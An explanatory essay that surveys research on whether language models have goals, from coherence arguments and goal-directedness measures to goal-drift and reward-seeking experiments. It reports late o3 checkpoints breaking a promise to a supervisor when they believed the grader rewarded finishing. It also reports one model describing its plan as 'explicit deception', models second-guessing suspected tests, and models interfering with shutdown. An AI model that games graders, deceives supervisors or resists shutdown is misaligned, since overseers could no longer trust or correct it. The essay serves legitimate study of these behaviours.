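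This result bears on an argument for expecting advanced AI to pursue goals. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap her drink for one she prefers. If she starts with tea, she can swap it for juice, then coffee, then tea again, ending up with the drink she started with and three pence poorer. *Coherence arguments* show that people who never choose in such self-defeating ways must act as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. A very capable AI would presumably not waste its resources like this, so it may seem to follow that it will pursue some goal.

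The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this does not follow. To see why, suppose a robot comes to three junctions and turns left (L) or right (R) at each, so there are eight possible histories, from LLL to RRR. If it goes LRL, it maximizes the utility function that gives LRL a value of 1 and the other seven histories a value of 0. If it had gone RRL, we could have chosen the function that gives 1 to RRL instead.

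Each of the eight histories has a function like this, so the claim that the robot maximizes some utility function doesn't rule out any of them. It would be true even if the robot tossed a coin at every junction. We also can't use it to predict which way the robot will turn at a fourth junction, because one function gives 1 to LRLL, another gives 1 to LRLR, and both fit everything the robot has done so far.

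Shah's critics mostly accept the mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as sound but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah's conclusion. Shah is right that coherence alone doesn't logically require a goal, but pressures could still make the systems people build more goal-directed.

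To make a claim about the robot that could turn out false, we have to name its goal before it sets off. Suppose we claim it wants to reach a charger, and the way to the charger is left, then right, then left. That claim rules out seven of the eight histories, and a robot that tossed coins would pass the test only one time in eight. If we move the charger and repeat the test three more times, the coin-tosser's chance of passing all four tests is one in 4,096. We can't use the function we fitted to the first run for these tests, because it contains nothing about chargers.

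### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this measure, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we predict its behaviour better by assuming it is trying to bring about that outcome than by guessing at random.

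In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. We suppose that it values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. We don't want to assume that the mouse is perfect at getting what it wants, so we consider a range of predictions. Each uses a number β for how reliably the mouse picks the better option, from 0 (at random) to infinity (always). The prediction π_β gives each option d in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). The score is then

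MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of options, E is the average over what the mouse actually does, and the logarithms are natural. If the mouse makes several decisions, we add the terms for each. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because in each prediction we assume as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and its behaviour is just as predictable.

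The measure avoids the triviality result only if we choose the outcomes sensibly. If we allow utility functions over the mouse's own movements, any mouse that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. We have to choose an outcome that the text affects, such as whether a program works.

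Another difficulty appeared in their experiments on a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. But when they searched for whichever utility function best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so it looked as if it wanted those squares in particular. Similarly, a woman who always buys her milk at the nearest shop may seem to want that shop in particular, until it closes and she buys her milk elsewhere.

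MacDermott and colleagues also note that when a system takes instructions, we have to count the instruction among the things it might care about. Suppose a robot stands between cheese and a strawberry and is told to fetch the cheese half the time and the strawberry the other half. An obedient robot fetches whichever one the instruction names, while a cheese-loving robot fetches the cheese whatever the instruction is.

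| | Score if the goal is cheese | Score if the goal is whatever the instruction names |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient robot | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cheese-loving robot | 0.69 | 0 |

The scores separate the two robots perfectly. But if every instruction had been to fetch the cheese, both robots would have fetched it every time, and all four scores would be 0.69. More data of that kind would not help. To find out whether a system has a persistent goal or is following an instruction, we have to change the instruction.

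The published measure scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour in the conditions where we observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour when conditions change, but they leave this to future work. Prediction under changed conditions matters most for safety, since people worry about what AI systems will do in situations their developers never tested.

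### Looking inside

On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behavior well, but many philosophers also require the right kind of internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein asked whether language models have the internal representations and the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They drew on experiments that read information out of a model's internal activity to argue that language models have representations by the standards of several philosophical theories. They found the evidence about dispositions inconclusive.

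Dispositions are the harder part to test. A model that argues for pacifism under one prompt and plans a war under another may have represented both positions accurately without being disposed to bring about either peace or war. It could still have a stable disposition to play whatever part the prompt gives it, which would be something like the obedient robot's goal.

Researchers have since found representations that affect what a model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. During training, the model's internal activity differed between tasks where cheating would be easy and tasks where it would be hard. When researchers pushed that activity away from the model's representation of its grader, the process that scores its work, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.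 So the representation affected the model's behavior. But the clerk would also file differently if she forgot what her supervisor wants, and that doesn't show that pleasing him is her final goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to combine internal evidence with behavioural tests. As systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals, because a system with bad goals may find it useful to behave well.

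### Effort towards an assigned goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, which is closer to diligence than to having a goal of its own. Success at a task is a poor measure of this propensity, because a weak model may try hard and fail. The researchers therefore tested each relevant skill on smaller subtasks, and compared the model's performance on the whole task with how well it could have done by using those skills fully. The tasks required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan.

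For example, suppose a model gathers the right information 90% of the time when that is its only task, and makes a good plan 80% of the time when given that information. If it used both skills fully, and its failures at each were independent, it would succeed at the combined task 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 36% of the time, its success rate is half of what its abilities allow.

Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short in this way. The result concerns only behaviourist wanting, and only towards an assigned goal. A low score could mean that the model made little effort to use its skills, or that it was bad at combining them, which is arguably a further skill. A high score would show that a model puts effort into the tasks people give it. The clerk would score high at filing, and so would Vera, who wants the archive complete for its own sake.

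### Drifting from an assigned goal

Other experiments test whether an agent keeps to its goal over a long series of steps. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, gave each agent a goal, such as maximizing profit, and then pressured it to pursue a competing one, such as reducing emissions. Some agents got a prompt that only described the goal, while others were also reminded that it was their "one and only goal". All the agents drifted under pressure, some much more than others, and the reminder reduced the drift significantly.

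The study also had agents pursue one goal as a means to another. For example, an agent with the final goal of minimizing emissions would first pursue profit for a while. The longer this phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing profit when they should have returned to minimizing emissions. This resembles a person who sets out to earn money for a purpose and ends up just earning money. But it may simply be because a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, which by then includes a long record of its own profitable decisions.

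An agent that resists the pressure hasn't shown that it has a persistent goal, because its instruction remains in force the whole time. The stronger prompt worked very well, which suggests that the agents were responding to how firmly they were instructed. That can be a good quality, but it tells us little about what they would do without the instruction.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closer to the right test because it changes the instruction. An agent spends 15 steps trying to maximize profit. The researchers then rewrite its original system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) to make its goal minimizing emissions, and run it for 10 more steps. Some models switched, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

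These models behaved like Vera, who carries on filing after the supervisor cancels the request, but their behaviour may have other explanations. The researchers edited the prompt without sending a message to announce the change, so the models may not have noticed it. They may also have given more weight to the 15 steps of profit-seeking in their context than to a line at the top. And in both phases the researchers applied pressure against whichever goal was in force, so in the last 10 steps the pressure was towards profit, and an agent that gave in to it would act the same way as one that still had its old goal.

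A modified experiment could separate some of these explanations. The user would state the new goal openly and ask the agent to repeat it, and nobody would apply pressure. In one version, researchers would also delete the agent's earlier messages.

| What the agent sees | An agent that follows its current instruction | An agent that continues whatever it was doing | An agent with a persistent goal of profit |
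|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction to maximize profit stays | Profit | Profit | Profit |
| The user replaces it with emissions | Emissions | Profit | Profit |
| The user replaces it, and researchers delete the earlier messages | Emissions | Emissions | Profit |

An experiment that only checks whether agents keep to their goal covers only the top row, where all three agents do the same thing. In the bottom row, an agent that still pursues profit can't be obeying its instruction or copying its own past decisions. The prediction for the persistent goal assumes that the agent has no reason to hide that goal.

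### Asking models what they prefer

Researchers can ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, instead of giving it a task. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many such forced choices and looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers, and the researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

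Despite the triviality result, coherent answers can be evidence if the researchers compare enough outcomes. With three outcomes there are three pairs, and so eight possible patterns of answers. Six of them fit a ranking and the other two are circular, so a model that answered at random would look coherent three times out of four. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random answers would fit a ranking only about once in ten million tries. A model whose answers about ten outcomes fit a ranking must therefore be drawing on something stable.

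A forced choice between two outcomes makes a model pick one even if it has no preference. If it tends to pick whichever option comes first, researchers can catch this by asking the question in both orders. It is harder to catch a model that breaks every tie in the same way for some irrelevant reason, such as choosing the outcome with the more cheerful wording. Its answers would form a perfect ranking even though it had no preference between the outcomes. If the researchers also allowed it to answer "no preference", many of its apparent preferences might disappear.

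A model has also read many human opinions about which outcomes are better, and it could give coherent answers by reporting them, just as a historian can rank a medieval king's aims without sharing them. The forced choices are therefore evidence of desire in the behavioural sense, which ranks options by what someone would choose, only if the model would act as it answers. Researchers could check this by giving the model a task in which it could quietly bring about the outcome it ranked higher.

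### Siding with the grader

The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomato plants may have wanted reward, or training may have given it a habit. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell these apart in language models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognize because it behaves just like one that cares about what the developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that.

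The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write in different styles, each matching what it believes the grader rewards.

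Two details of the design rule out simpler explanations. The documents described what the grader and the users wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't just imitate an example. The researchers also gave the users the opposite preference to the grader's, because in early trials a model that read about only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, decided that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

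To check the method, the researchers trained one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version aimed to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that this version hadn't learned its role well. They may be right, but the error is still a reason to be cautious when the method finds a small preference for the grader.

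They then applied the method to four *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed little over the run, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to everything they read. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

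In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its work. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
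|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing as when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

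This is strong evidence against habit. Max carries papers to the cabinet at two whatever he believes about the cabinet, while the late checkpoint's behavior changed with its beliefs about what would earn reward. Obedience is also a poor explanation, since the prompt contained no instruction to please the grader. Perhaps the model took the grader's preferences as the best guide to what OpenAI really wanted, just as an employee might discount speeches about honesty after seeing bonuses go to people who cut corners. But in one transcript the model recalled what the leadership wanted and described its own plan as "explicit deception". The researchers picked that transcript to illustrate the finding, so we don't know how typical it is.

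Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on whether a model has a persistent goal, because a model could want reward on any task. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking more narrowly, as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model that thinks about graders when it writes code may not do so in conversation.

Their definition also leaves open whether reward is a final or an instrumental end. A model might want high marks for their own sake, or it might want them so that its developers don't change some other goal it has. Both models would follow the grader in these tests. They would behave differently, and the difference would matter most, once nobody was grading them or once their marks no longer affected anything else they cared about.

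Two further results show that the effect depends heavily on the training. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of models that other people had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make every model a reward-seeker. But one person's attempt on one model does little to undermine the result for o3, which went through a different training run.

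### Why a trait spreads in training

If reward-seeking grew during o3's training, we would like to know why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common in reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, which reasons from an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

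Suppose training consists of 10,000 successful attempts spread evenly across some environments, each of which has its own trick for getting a high score. Training reinforces each trick up to 5,000 times if there are two environments, but at most 100 times if there are a hundred. A model that works out what the grader rewards and then does it can succeed in every environment, so training could reinforce that strategy 10,000 times in either case.

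The same reasoning applies to a model that works out what its *users* want and does that, because this strategy also works in every environment where the grader rewards what users want. Varied training should therefore favour general strategies over narrow tricks, but it won't favour reward-seeking over doing what users want, or the reverse, unless some environments reward one more than the other. Reward-seeking has the advantage where a grader has flaws that a model can exploit.

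A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes under selection. Leaving out changes that don't come from selection, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) / average w

Here s is how much of the trait an attempt shows, w is the weight training gives it, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose half of a model's attempts mention the grader (s = 1) and half don't (s = 0), and training gives them average weights of 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%.

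This calculation holds even if mentioning the grader did not help earn the reward. Perhaps the attempts that mentioned it were also more careful, and the care earned the reward. In a simulation, the researchers made reward depend on a hidden quality of each action, and gave the actions a trait that was correlated with that quality but did not affect reward. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with reward and declined when the correlation was negative.

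If a model talks about graders more and more as training goes on, we can't infer that it wants reward. The talk might increase only because it accompanies actions that training rewards, without causing them. This is a good reason to prefer experiments that change a model's beliefs about the grader and check whether its actions change too, as Højmark and colleagues did.

### When a model suspects a test

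All these experiments are harder to interpret if the model realizes it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe cases where the prompt stated the preferences of the grader and of other parties. One model put users first because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap. This is partly why the researchers put such information into training documents instead of the prompt, although even then the late o3 checkpoint sometimes wondered whether it was being tested.

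OpenAI had met the same problem when it examined o3's reasoning from late in the run. In some scenarios the model speculated so elaborately about its situation that researchers found it difficult to say whether it thought it was in training or in a test of its alignment. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a common reaction to that reasoning, that o3 merely wanted reward on the current task and was therefore less worrying, and responds that "we can't tell what it is". Researchers would traditionally test a model's honesty to find out whether it seeks reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, but nearly any interaction led o3 to speculate about what the environment was really about.

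In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. This behavior could come from an assigned task as easily as from a goal of their own.

A model that suspects it is being tested can mislead researchers in either direction. It may have no hidden goal but do something odd because it thinks it is in a puzzle and is trying to give the expected answer. A model with a hidden goal of profit may pass the experiment with the changed instructions by switching to emissions as soon as the user asks, which would make its results match those of an obedient agent. To detect that goal, researchers would need a situation the model didn't recognize as a test, or a way to read the goal from its internal activity. Even a goal that appeared in every situation might be one the developers had given the model deliberately, such as honesty, so researchers would also have to identify the goal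 before deciding whether to worry about it.
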